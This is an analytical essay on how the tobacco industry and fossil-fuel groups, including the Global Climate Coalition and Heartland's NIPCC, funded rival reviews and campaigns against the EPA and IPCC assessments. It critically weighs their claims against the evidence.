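Unlike exposure measurements, a conference could answer a review by the Surgeon General or the EPA, because its organisers could publish a whole volume of reviews at once. On 8 August 1989 Andrew Whist, a senior vice-president of Philip Morris, proposed one in a memo. SourceWatch's *McGill ETS Symposium*, a polemical page most useful for the documents it quotes, reproduces much of the memo. Whist wanted "an impressive document" that could neutralise two forthcoming reviews, one of them the EPA's risk assessment. He expected 60 or 65 scientists and a cost of $450,000 to $500,000, which he suggested splitting with Reynolds and the Tobacco Institute. He also wanted an unusually fast publisher, so that the right readers would have the volume before the two reviews came out.

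The meeting took place at McGill University in Montreal on 3 and 4 November. Accounts differ on who chose the speakers. In his memo Whist wrote that "we plan to select a keynote presenter" for each major health question. Rupp testified that the academic organisers, Donald Ecobichon and Joseph Wu, made all the final decisions, though they consulted him. Ecobichon had already worked for the tobacco industry through Covington & Burling, and Wu's comments were among the Tobacco Institute's submissions to a hearing the following year on smoking in buses. According to an industry report written before the symposium, the institute's consultants were expected to give seven of the ten keynote papers, as well as the summary.

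Rupp testified that the organisers encouraged the scientists to say whatever they wanted, and that some participants had never consulted for the industry. The organisers did not announce the meeting in advance, he said, because an earlier conference at Georgetown University had to be cancelled after government officials and others pressed participants to withdraw. If he was right, the industry's opponents were partly to blame for the secrecy. But Whist himself wanted the event to stay "closed and private" until the monograph appeared, and he told his colleagues that security was vital. When Ecobichon warned that he could not very well keep out other members of McGill's medical faculty, the planners decided that it "probably won't hurt" to have a few people there whom the industry had not invited.

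The invitation letter of 28 September did not mention the industry's role, according to SourceWatch. Rupp testified that the organisers disclosed the source of the money in the published proceedings, Ecobichon and Wu's *Environmental tobacco smoke* (1990). RightOnCanada's *The “McGill conference” is today cited as a model for the manipulation* (2012), a campaign site's account of a report in Le Monde, names the Institute for International Health and Development as the funder. The institute, whose name gives little hint of a link to tobacco, was created by two Philip Morris consultants, according to SourceWatch.

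The proceedings ran to 389 pages. In a memo after the symposium, Philip Morris staff called it the most careful and thorough review of the science ever conducted, and said that 82 leading scientists had found the data "inconsistent with the notion that ETS [environmental tobacco smoke] is a health hazard." These claims went well beyond Whist's original agenda, which was for speakers to explain what was known and unknown and recommend further research. The staff wanted to use the material "to block attempts by governments" to restrict smoking because of its effects on bystanders. The volume was also meant for readers abroad, and British American Tobacco later quarreled with a consultant over a $30,000 bill for a Spanish translation.

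The proceedings of 11 symposia on passive smoking appeared between 1965 and 1993 without peer review, although symposium papers look like journal articles. The tobacco industry sponsored six of the symposia. Bero and her colleagues compared 297 symposium articles with 100 journal articles on the subject. Reviews made up 41 per cent of the symposium articles and 10 per cent of the journal articles. The symposium articles supported the industry's position more often (46 per cent against 20) and disclosed their funding less often (22 per cent against 60).

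In December 1989 the Tobacco Institute's advisers discussed a plan to display scientific agreement through a white paper with up to 150 co-authors. Gio Gori, a former official at the National Institutes of Health, proposed to draft the paper, send it to other scientists and revise it until it was acceptable. He put the cost at $200,000 to $250,000. SourceWatch lists this only as a proposal.

### The European Working Group

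The European Working Group, which reported in 1996, was closer to a conventional expert panel. Philip Morris Europe, British American Tobacco and Rothmans International commissioned it to assess the evidence on second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and Professor Jeffrey Idle chaired it. The companies, or people they had engaged, chose its members, whereas governments and observer organisations nominate the IPCC's authors. The sponsorship was publicly known, since The Independent named all three companies in its news story.

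The group put the relative risk of lung cancer at 1.01 for people who lived with a smoker and 1.04 for people who worked with smokers. Idle called these figures "virtually meaningless in scientific terms". That is a reasonable description of a relative risk of 1.01, but other reviewers of much the same literature arrived at about 1.2. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke*, published a year later, still found an excess risk of 26 per cent after adjusting for biases in both directions and for diet.

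In 1998 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published a large European study, begun ten years earlier, which found that lung cancer risk in non-smokers was 16 per cent higher for those exposed to a spouse's smoke and 17 per cent higher for those exposed at work. Neither increase was statistically significant, so the study could not have settled the argument alone, but both are close to the pooled estimates and well above the working group's.

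Richard Springall, a consultant statistician, defended the low figures by saying that past studies had failed to account for biases in the data. Misclassification is a real bias, but the size of the correction depends on how often smokers deny that they smoke, and the industry was also paying for evidence on that. In 1995 the statistician Peter Lee published a study of Japanese couples that supported the misclassification argument. The law firm Covington & Burling had managed the project, a tobacco company scientist had supervised it, and the companies had considered using the Center for Indoor Air Research as "a cover" for the payments. Lee accurately acknowledged support from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but did not mention the law firm's role. Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data and reported in 2005 that Lee's analysis left out results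 that did not support the misclassification argument, and that the full data led to a different conclusion.

The working group's two numbers and a professor's verdict were much easier for newspapers to report than an argument about misclassification. Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking research published between 1981 and 1994, 62 per cent had concluded that the research was controversial, and about half of the newspaper articles had quoted an industry representative. The group had also considered only lung cancer, not diseases such as bronchitis and emphysema, so even a correct finding of no cancer risk would not have shown that smoky rooms were safe.

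### Barnes and Bero's study of 106 reviews

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California searched two medical databases, Medline and Embase, and a collection of symposium proceedings for English-language reviews of the health effects of passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. They found 106. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what hypotheses Barnes and Bero were testing. The assessors and one of the researchers also classified each review's conclusion as "harmful" or "not harmful". Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew the authors had received its funding or taken part in activities it sponsored.

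Of the 31 reviews by affiliated authors, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Of the 75 reviews by other authors, 10 (13 per cent) reached that conclusion. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, affiliation was the only factor associated with the conclusion (odds ratio 88.4, 95 per cent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

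BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this as "88 times more likely", which misreads an odds ratio. The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2 among affiliated authors and 10 to 65 among the rest, and the odds ratio compares those two odds. Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to find no harm, which is still a very large difference. The confidence interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews concluded that second-hand smoke is harmful.

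The study cannot show that industry money changed anyone's conclusions. Bero later labelled the variable "tobacco industry sponsored" and wrote that sponsorship appears to influence conclusions, but an affiliated author might not have been paid for that particular review, and might have been a sceptic before dealing with the industry. Rupp described something like the second possibility in his testimony for the U.S. Department of Justice. He denied telling consultants what to conclude and said he was confident that any objective expert who read the literature would find the case against second-hand smoke unproven, which he said had happened "time after time". Barnes and Bero's figures make this hard to accept, because only 13 per cent of the reviews by unaffiliated authors concluded that there was no harm. Even if Rupp's clients only recruited existing sceptics, officials who counted reviews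 would have got a distorted picture of expert opinion.

The finding that quality made no difference is much less secure. The confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the study could have missed a large effect. A count of reviews also cannot establish whether passive smoking is harmful. Ten of the reviews that found no harm had no known tie to the industry. Readers at the time could rarely check for such ties, because three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding.

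### The challenge to the EPA's assessment

In its 1992 assessment, the EPA attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers to second-hand smoke. It pooled 11 American studies and obtained a relative risk of 1.19, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.35. Most researchers use 95% intervals, which are wider, and the EPA had done so in an early draft. The agency defended the change by saying that it was testing only whether smoke raises the risk of cancer, and had no reason to suspect that smoke lowers it. A 90% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at the usual 5% level.

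Critics accused the agency of changing the standard between drafts to get a significant result. It is fair to object to such a change, but it made little difference here. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 1.01 to 1.39, which is still just above 1. Critics had a better point about the choice of studies. The agency left a large American study from 1992 out of its pooled estimate, and with a lower limit so close to 1, one unfavourable study might have made the result non-significant. However, the EPA also considered studies from other countries, the chemistry of the smoke and the known effects of active smoking.

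Some critics of the EPA report were not on the industry's side. Rupp could cite doubts from the Congressional Research Service, and Regulation (1993), the Cato Institute's magazine, published a long critique. Bero, a critic of the industry, accepts that some of the industry's criticisms were valid and that the EPA improved the report in response. She adds that the volume of industry comments probably delayed the report's release.

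Some of the criticism was less independent of the industry than it looked. In 1993 John Luik, a Canadian writer, attacked the assessment in the magazine Bostonia. Industry documents show that he had corresponded regularly with the chairman of the European cigarette manufacturers' confederation about the article's content and where to publish it. A reviewer for an academic journal had called his criticism of the 90% confidence interval "manifestly false".

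Philip Morris also campaigned, particularly in Europe, for standards of "good epidemiological practice" under which officials would disregard any relative risk below 2. Every pooled estimate for passive smoking and lung cancer was below 2, so this rule would have excluded the evidence however many studies agreed. Even a statistician who disliked the EPA's 90% interval could reject such a rule, because a 20% increase in risk can cause many deaths when millions of people are exposed. The European Union had adopted no such standard by late 2000. The company had more success in the United States, where it helped bring about a 1998 law that opened the data from federally funded research to public requests. It also helped shape the Data Quality Act of 2000, which gave companies another way to challenge an agency's evidence. Individual critics may have been sincere, but Kessler later found, in passages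 that the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation reproduces, that the companies privately recognised the hazard they were denying.

Tobacco companies and growers also sued the EPA in North Carolina. In July 1998 Judge William Osteen ruled in their favour. He held that the agency had not properly consulted an advisory group that included industry representatives, as the law required. Although Bero describes the companies' victory as procedural, Osteen also criticised the science, concluding that the agency had decided on an answer in advance, then selected data and changed its methods to support it. He struck out the agency's chapters on lung cancer.

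An appeals court unanimously overturned Osteen's decision in December 2002. The judges held that they lacked jurisdiction because the assessment did not itself regulate anyone, so it was not the kind of agency action a court could review. The assessment stood, but the judges did not decide whether Osteen's scientific criticisms were right. Corr (2002), in *Federal Court Ruling Upholding EPA Finding that Secondhand Smoke is a Carcinogen*, nevertheless welcomed the ruling for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids as "a triumph of sound science".

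### How long the bans were delayed

For more than four years, opponents of a smoking ban could tell legislators that a federal court had thrown out the government's main finding on lung cancer. Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks, who contributed a panel to Bero's chapter, write that the campaign kept the assessment in doubt until 2002 and delayed protective laws, but they do not say by how long. A credible estimate would have to separate the effect of the reviews and the lawsuit from that of ordinary lobbying, and places with the same science acted at very different speeds. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces from 1995, while the lawsuit was still pending. Two years later, the state's environmental agency published a broader assessment that covered heart disease and children's health and answered the industry's criticisms of the federal one.

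The clearest setback was at OSHA, which proposed a national rule on indoor air in 1994. During the hearings Rupp questioned witnesses on behalf of about 20 scientists who had submitted statements at the Tobacco Institute's request and expense. The examiner made him announce this each time, about 500 times by his own estimate. OSHA withdrew the proposal in December 2001, on the grounds that many states, towns and employers had restricted smoking in the meantime. Those restrictions did not protect people in workplaces where neither local law nor the employer restricted smoking, and OSHA never issued a national rule. Rupp's testimony that OSHA closed the proceeding in 1997 because it had found no significant risk was incorrect.

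## The Global Climate Coalition against the IPCC, 1989–2002

The Global Climate Coalition, an American business lobby against limits on greenhouse gases, was more open about its purpose than the tobacco industry's research council had been. Company and trade association staff filled its science committee. Its members attended IPCC meetings, commented on drafts and wrote short papers disputing the results, but the coalition never convened a rival expert panel or published a full counter-assessment. In 1996 it accused the IPCC of doctoring the most important chapter of its Second Assessment Report. The accusation had little effect on governments, but the United States still rejected the climate treaty that the coalition opposed.

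### Members and money

The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony made global warming a national issue. The sociologist Robert Brulle traces its history in *Advocating inaction* (2022), using tax filings, press reports, congressional testimony and interviews. The coalition grew from 16 member organisations to 79 within two years and later had between 45 and 70. Electric utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up about 45 per cent of the membership on average, and oil and gas companies about 15 per cent, although the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies from the start.

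Members' dues funded the coalition entirely from 1994 onwards. That year, each company paid between $2,500 and $10,000. The coalition recorded $8.3 million in spending from 1994 to 2001, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. This was far less than the tobacco council's $300 million, but it understates what the members spent on the cause. In 1997, the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the coming treaty.

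By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments, which it repeated for a decade: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would damage the economy, and developing countries had to take part.

### The science committee

The Science and Technology Assessment Committee handled the first argument. Its co-chairs were Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, and Porter Womeldorff of the utility Illinois Power. Exxon, Ford, General Motors and several coal-burning utilities also had employees on it. The fullest account of its work is the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a hostile but well-documented study by a group that investigates opponents of climate policy. The coalition's "IPCC Tracker" budget paid for company scientists to attend IPCC meetings, take part in the process and write up the findings. It made up about 30 per cent of all committee spending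 from 1994 to 1996 and passed $78,000 in 1996.

Much of this was legitimate, since the IPCC invites comments from outside organisations and a comment can be good even if it comes from an oil company. The committee's members tracked their influence, and in Climate Files' *1996 GCC STAC October Meeting Minutes* they highlighted where officials had adopted their recommendations.

The coalition was less open about who was working with it. At the UN climate negotiations in Geneva in July 1996, 28 people registered as its delegates. Another 17 people from member companies wore the badges of eight other organisations. Those 17 included all three members of the science committee who attended. The Climate Investigations Center calls this bad faith. Companies often belong to several associations, so wearing another group's badge is weak evidence of bad faith by itself, but the representatives regrouped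 afterwards to share notes and draft language. A delegate from a small country could easily have mistaken their joint campaign for the views of several independent groups.

The coalition also paid outsiders to write reports. Shortly before the first conference of the parties to the UN climate treaty, held in Berlin in spring 1995, it sponsored one by AccuWeather, a commercial forecasting company. AccuWeather concluded that severe weather had not increased and had no link with climate change. According to Brulle, climate scientists widely dismissed the report as inaccurate and noted that the National Climatic Data Center, the federal archive of weather records, had published contrary findings. AccuWeather was well known, but forecasting next week's storms takes different skills from finding a trend in decades of records. Even if the records had shown no increase in storms, they could not have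 shown that further warming would leave storms unchanged.

Despite the report, the conference adopted the Berlin Mandate, a decision to negotiate numerical limits on developed countries' emissions. The exemption for developing countries later gave the coalition its most effective argument.

A 1997 report on health may have been closer to a disguised counter-assessment. The science committee wanted a reputable doctor who would dispute that climate change threatened health. It apparently failed to find one and gave a contract to the American Council on Science and Health, a think tank that Mobil's foundation also supported. The coalition obtained editorial discretion over the final text. The 1997 report, the council's *Global Climate Change and Human Health*, described the links between warming and disease as hypothetical and named no corporate funder. Its subject and description match the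 contract, but the Climate Investigations Center found no document that definitely connects the report to it.

### The 1995 primer

In December 1995 Bernstein drafted a guide to climate science for the coalition, "Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer". According to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, he wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and for the potential impact of human emissions on climate was "well established and cannot be denied". He also described the remaining uncertainties, which were more useful to his employers.

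The draft ended with five pages on "contrarian theories". Bernstein considered the work of Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, and Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He thought the contrarians raised interesting questions about climate processes but did "not offer convincing arguments" against the conventional account of warming.

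The committee cut those five pages at its meeting in January 1996. Attendees included representatives of Mobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the Western Fuels Association, a coal group with its own campaign against climate fears. Climate Files' summary of the minutes gives no reason for the cut.

Meanwhile, the coalition kept citing Lindzen and Michaels in public. In its bulletin for December 1995, the month of Bernstein's draft, it referred readers to both men and asserted that there was "no credible scientific evidence" that human activity had caused climatic changes. A background paper attached to the science committee's April 1996 minutes cited them again, along with the physicist Fred Singer, who later founded the NIPCC. Climate Files' *1996 Global Climate Coalition Science and Technology April Minutes and Membership* sets the paper beside Bernstein's verdict that Lindzen's evidence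 was "still weak".

The draft became public through discovery in two lawsuits by car dealers, and in April 2009 Andrew Revkin reported in the New York Times that the coalition had ignored its own scientists. His story was partly wrong because he contrasted the primer with a public background paper that disputed the science and did not account for a later version of that paper. The coalition distributed the later version in 1998, and it had existed in some form as early as 1995. In it the coalition acknowledged a consensus that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and said the disagreement was over the "rate and magnitude" of the effect. Revkin told SEJournal, the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists, that he had downloaded this version but not read it carefully enough, and he called the error his worst in 26 years. He maintained that the removal of the critique of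 the contrarians was still news, and the Times confirmed that the later version did not contain it either.

People often cite the primer as proof that the industry privately accepted everything it denied. Brulle describes it as showing that human-driven climate change was "an established fact". But Bernstein's best-known sentence concerns only the potential effect of emissions and leaves open how much warming they had already caused. The coalition admitted some of this publicly. It never disclosed that its own scientist had examined the sceptics' arguments and found them weak, and it kept recommending those sceptics to journalists and officials.

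### Quoting the chapters against the summary

In the spring of 1996 the committee also had a collection of quotations from the chapters of the IPCC's Second Assessment Report, chosen to highlight the uncertainties. An accompanying note explained that using the chapters had an advantage because they came from "a rigorous peer review", whereas the Summaries for Policymakers came from "a government negotiation". This distinction is fair, and the chapters contain the detail behind the summaries.

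But the selection was unfair. In Climate Files' *1997 GCC "Highlights From the 1995 Second Assessment Report"*, a similar collection from the following year, the coalition quoted the IPCC as writing that higher carbon dioxide levels may help plants use water and nutrients more efficiently. It left out the IPCC's next statement, which warned that climate change would probably be too fast and too large to avoid some forest decline by the time carbon dioxide had doubled. The quotation was accurate but selective, and a reader would have drawn the opposite lesson from the full passage.

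Some of the committee's objections were reasonable. In April 1996 Bronson Gardner, who worked on the coalition's behalf, listed eight issues that he thought the IPCC had treated inadequately. One was the meaning of the new report's summary phrase "discernible human influence". He pointed out that scientists and policymakers might understand the phrase differently, and asked whether natural causes could explain most of the observed warming. Someone who accepted that humans had some influence on the climate could reasonably ask the same question.

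### Chapter 8

Chapter 8 dealt with detection, which means showing that the climate has changed by more than its natural variability would explain, and attribution, which means identifying the cause. The IPCC had reached a consensus on both for the first time. It summed up the chapter in the Summary for Policymakers, where, after several lines of caveats about how hard the human influence was to measure, it concluded that "the balance of evidence" pointed to a discernible human influence on global climate.

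Edwards and Schneider (1997) explain in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that earlier models, which included only carbon dioxide, implied that the world should have warmed by about 1°C over the past century, twice as much as it had, and that the Northern Hemisphere should have warmed more than the Southern. Michaels had been right to point out this mismatch. Modellers then added sulphate particles, which come from burning coal and oil, reflect sunlight and cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere. The simulated temperature pattern now resembled the observed one, and the resemblance grew over time, as it should if human influence was increasing.

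Temperatures in the stratosphere helped to separate the possible causes of warming. A brighter sun would warm both the stratosphere and the surface, while greenhouse gases warm the surface and cool the stratosphere. The stratosphere was cooling, though ozone loss accounted for part of that. Edwards and Schneider still estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that the match in patterns, taken by itself, was a coincidence. The IPCC's confidence came from combining this match with physical theory and records of past climates, such as tree rings and ice cores.

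Ben Santer, the American scientist who led the chapter's writing, presented it to delegates from 96 countries in Madrid in November 1995. Several oil-producing and developing countries objected, and the delegate from Kenya proposed dropping the chapter. The chair invited the critics to work on the wording with the authors. The Kenyan delegate spent several hours with them and came back satisfied. Saudi Arabia, which had led the opposition, sent nobody to the drafting group and then objected to its text. Schneider, a Stanford climatologist who was there, recalled that Saudi delegates often raised objections soon after the coalition's representative passed them notes.

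The working group accepted the chapter at Madrid. In early December, after consulting his co-authors, Santer revised it. He clarified some passages, as reviewers and delegates had asked, and removed the "Concluding Summary" at the end so that the chapter, like all the others, had only an executive summary at the front. Sir John Houghton, co-chairman of the working group, had authorised the changes, but nobody reviewed the chapter again before the full IPCC accepted the report in Rome later that month.

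In the spring of 1996 the coalition sent journalists a paper entitled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'", a phrase that echoed the ethnic cleansing of the recent war in Bosnia. The coalition had compared the pre-Madrid draft with the published chapter, and claimed that the deletions hid serious doubts about blaming human activity for climate change. Energy Daily, a trade newspaper, reported the charges on 22 May. Three weeks later they reached a much larger audience when the Wall Street Journal published *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, an opinion article by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Seitz counted more than 15 sections that the authors had changed or deleted after scientists had accepted the text. He wrote that nearly all the changes "worked to remove hints of the skepticism" that many scientists felt. He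 had not attended the meetings, and he did not contact Santer before publishing.

Santer and some 40 other IPCC scientists and officials, including Schneider, argued in a letter of reply that IPCC rules had required the changes, because authors must respond to comments. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, and the two co-chairmen of the working group quoted the US government's review of the chapter, which had called it essential that the authors "modify their text in an appropriate manner following discussion in Madrid". The American Meteorological Society wrote in support of Santer. Nature's editors judged the coalition's analysis to be politically motivated and generally false, but also thought that the revisions might have produced "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's broad conclusions. Santer spent most of that summer answering the charges instead of doing research.

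### Whether the complaint was justified

The IPCC's rules at the time could not settle the argument because they did not define when a chapter became final. Edwards and Schneider conclude that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. On this reading, Santer's side overstated its case by claiming that the rules required the changes, and Seitz was wrong to call them unauthorised. Schneider was not a neutral judge, since he had helped with the drafting in Madrid and signed Santer's letter, but this makes his concession about the rules more persuasive.

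The critics had therefore found a real defect. Governments rely on these reports, and an author should not be able to revise a disputed chapter after the last review unless someone else checks the result. The later acceptance in Rome was a weak safeguard because it did not involve going through the wording. Edwards and Schneider agreed that the IPCC needed a clear closing point, though they thought another round of approval would slow the process and do little to improve the science.

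The accusation of fraud is much weaker. Governments had agreed the summary's key sentence in Madrid before Santer made his deletions, so the deletions cannot have tricked them into agreeing. None of the IPCC's member countries backed the complaint, and the published report still discussed the uncertainties about attribution often and at length. Only Nature's point about emphasis remains, and it is a fair criticism of an editor. The coalition and its allies had no evidence for the political motive they alleged, and they took their case to newspapers without asking any independent expert to check it.

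The coalition also used the report in two ways that were hard to reconcile. In April its science committee recommended the chapters because they had passed a rigorous peer review, but by late May the coalition was telling journalists that the review of the most important chapter had been corrupted.

### The response in Geneva

The timing of the attack suggests that the coalition wanted to influence the negotiations in Geneva in July 1996, where governments would decide what to do with the new assessment. If that was the aim, it failed. On 17 July Tim Wirth, the American under-secretary of state for global affairs, told the conference that "the science is convincing" and that the United States would support binding targets, which it had always resisted. An IPCC official, speaking anonymously to Brulle, called the attack "totally ineffective". The official had an obvious interest in saying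 so, but the reversal of American policy five weeks after Seitz's article supports the claim.

Brulle also overstates the parties' support for the assessment by writing that they "fully endorsed" it. IISD's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996) shows that they were divided. Ministers issued a Geneva Declaration that endorsed the assessment and singled out its finding of a discernible human influence on climate, but the conference as a whole only took note of the declaration. Saudi Arabia read out a formal objection on behalf of 13 other countries, including Russia, Iran and Nigeria. The delegates could not agree on a text about how to use the assessment, so they deleted both competing paragraphs, and the Marshall Islands called the outcome a "victory for the minority". OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, told the conference that the IPCC had broken the rules by implying a consensus among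 scientists.

Oil producers had blocked agreement on the assessment at a meeting in February and March, before the coalition's paper appeared, and they had clear economic reasons for doing so. The coalition may have given them better talking points, but there is no sign that it changed any government's position.

The coalition also began to lose members over its stance on the science. BP left in October 1996, explaining that policy should be considered once the link between greenhouse gases and climate change could no longer be discounted, even without conclusive proof. Eight more companies, including Ford, had left by 2000.

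### The Senate and Kyoto

The coalition did much better in Washington, where it relied mainly on its other two arguments. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so more than a third of them can block one. In July 1997, five months before governments were due to complete a treaty in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The coalition helped the two senators gather support, and its chairman, the petroleum industry lobbyist William O'Keefe, said it met members of Congress every week.

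The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), a nonbinding resolution, declared that the United States should not sign any agreement that set new emissions limits for developed countries unless it also set them for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution does not dispute the IPCC's findings. The senators even objected to the exemption for developing countries because it was inconsistent with "the need for global action on climate change".

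Byrd himself seems to have accepted that there was a problem. In *Statement of Senator Robert C. Byrd*, he worried that the treaty could hurt American industry while failing to deal with "a looming threat to the global environment". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed the treaty and had no reason to exaggerate his environmental concern, reported in its newsletter that he hoped the vote would help American negotiators obtain a truly global agreement.

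Hagel, by contrast, called the science "inconclusive and contradictory" in the debate and argued that nobody should adopt a solution before being certain of the problem (Congressional Record, *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1997). He cited Michaels and Lindzen, whose arguments Bernstein had rejected a year and a half earlier, and put an article by Singer into the record. The coalition had not published Bernstein's five pages, which another senator could otherwise have read out in reply.

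Doubt about the science therefore helped the resolution, since it made any cost look harder to justify. But it cannot explain why the vote was unanimous. Byrd and Hagel had written the resolution about cost and fairness, so senators could support it whether or not they accepted the IPCC's conclusion. The fairness argument also had support well beyond the fossil fuel companies. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) collects the hearings, where witnesses included trade unionists from the AFL-CIO and the president of the Nebraska Farm Bureau. Hagel told the Senate that China would overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, a concern that senators could take seriously without any help from the coalition.

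The cost argument came more from the coalition and its consultants. An article by the Republican politician Jack Kemp, which Hagel also put into the record, cited an estimate by the consulting firm Charles River Associates that the administration's plans would reduce national output by 3.3 per cent. The same firm had produced studies for the coalition. According to Brulle, Paul Bernstein, a leading author of the coalition's economic studies, later acknowledged that he and his colleagues had deliberately not examined the full costs of failing to act. An estimate that leaves out those costs may be correct about the price of a policy, but it can't show whether the policy is worth having. The Clinton administration helped its opponents by promising its own economic model for more than a year and then abandoning it a week before the vote.

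The protocol completed in Kyoto in December 1997 exempted developing countries, so it did not meet the Senate's first condition. Clinton never submitted it for ratification. In 1998 the coalition considered another large publicity campaign but could not raise the money, because its members thought the resolution and the Republican majority in the Senate were enough protection. It continued to publicise cost estimates instead, and that June it circulated a commissioned study that put the direct cost of Kyoto at $2,700 for a family of four.

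President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. Three months later, officials prepared talking points for a meeting with the coalition, which included the line that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". Historians and campaigners often quote this line as proof of the coalition's influence. It is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because officials flatter the lobbyists they meet and "in part" does not specify how much the input mattered. The coalition's public relations firm, E. Bruce Harrison, also took credit for turning the press coverage and for President Clinton's 1993 decision to rely on voluntary measures, but it did so in material used to attract new clients.

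Brulle notes that the government took no successful action to limit American carbon emissions while the coalition existed, and that other industry groups, large companies and think tanks were working for the same result. The coalition probably helped make the vote so lopsided, but it is much less likely that the Senate would have ratified Kyoto if the coalition had not existed, since so many senators and unions objected to the exemption for developing countries.

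By then the coalition had little left to do. In March 2000 it had restricted its membership to trade associations, so individual companies no longer faced the embarrassment of being members. In January 2002 it announced that it had disbanded.

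## The Heartland Institute's Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change

The Global Climate Coalition disputed the IPCC's work for a decade but never assembled scientists to write a rival report. The physicist Fred Singer, one of the sceptics it recommended, did. In 2003 his small group, the Science and Environmental Policy Project, organised a meeting in Milan to plan an independent review of the evidence before the IPCC's next assessment. In 2008 he and the Heartland Institute published the first document from the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, *Nature, Not Human Activity, Rules the Climate*. It listed 24 contributors from 14 countries and opened with a foreword by Frederick Seitz, who had accused the IPCC of deception in 1996. The 48-page document was subtitled as the Summary for Policymakers of a report that the panel did not publish until the following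 year. Heartland distributed about 100,000 copies.

Heartland released the full report, the 880-page *Climate Change Reconsidered*, at a conference in Washington in June 2009. The American Spectator's *The Nongovernmental Report on Global Warming*, an article by a Heartland writer, contrasted it with the climate policies of President Obama and the Democrats in Congress. By then the Center for the Study of Carbon Dioxide and Global Change, run by Craig Idso, had joined as a third sponsor. An interim volume followed in 2011. The second series covered physical science in 2013, biological impacts in 2014 and fossil fuels in 2019. Singer, Idso and Robert Carter, a geologist based in Australia, led the 2013 volume, which nearly two dozen scientists and professors helped write, according to WORLD's *A second opinion on global warming*. Carter died in 2016 and Singer in 2020, and the panel appears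 to have published no major volume since 2019.

### The case for a second opinion

The panel describes its work as a "second opinion" on the evidence that the IPCC has reviewed or failed to review. Singer argued in 2008 that the IPCC was "pre-programmed" to support the theory of human-caused warming. On this view, governments set up the IPCC to find a human influence, so its authors neglect natural causes and leave out contrary studies.

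The IPCC's governing principles give this argument some support. In a passage that EPA officials quoted in 2009, they define its role as assessing information about the "risk of human-induced climate change", so governments did ask about a human effect. But a committee assessing the risk of a drug can still find the drug safe. Similarly, the IPCC concluded in its first report, in 1990, that the warming observed so far could be largely natural. It changed its answer in 1995, when the evidence had improved, and its authors still have to set out well-supported dissenting views.

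Singer and Idso recruited the panel's authors themselves, for a project meant to contradict the IPCC. The panel's selection of authors was therefore more biased than the IPCC selection process it criticizes.

### Two claims against the record

The title of the 2008 summary attributes the climate to nature rather than human activity. Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate (2008) objected that this was at best a false dichotomy, since natural and human causes can operate together. Natural causes produced the ice ages, but that does not show what has caused the warming since the mid-20th century. The sun is the obvious natural candidate, but its output has not risen since about 1980, while the Earth has warmed considerably. The cooling of the stratosphere is also evidence against the sun as the cause. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the sun and volcanoes together had changed the global temperature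 by no more than about 0.1°C in either direction since the late 19th century.

The panel's other main claim is that carbon dioxide has only a weak effect. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. If nothing else changed, a doubling would warm the surface by slightly more than 1°C. Most climate scientists expect further warming from feedbacks, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and because melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity. In their summary that year, the NIPCC editors put the warming from a doubling at 0.3 to 1.1°C without feedbacks or other influences, and wrote that almost half of it must already have happened. They expected at most a few tenths of a degree more.

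The effect of carbon dioxide is logarithmic, meaning each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so the panel's range can be roughly checked against past warming. The concentration rose from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to about 400 in the middle of the 2010s. Since log₂(400/280) is about 0.51, this rise had about half the effect of a doubling. The panel's range therefore implies that carbon dioxide had caused between 0.15 and 0.55°C of warming. The world in 2011–2020 was about 1.1°C warmer than in the late 19th century, twice the upper figure. The comparison is crude because other greenhouse gases have added to the warming, particles from burning fuel have offset some of it, and the oceans have not finished warming. Still, if the panel's range is right, something else must have caused at least half a degree of the warming, and changes in the sun cannot explain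 that much.

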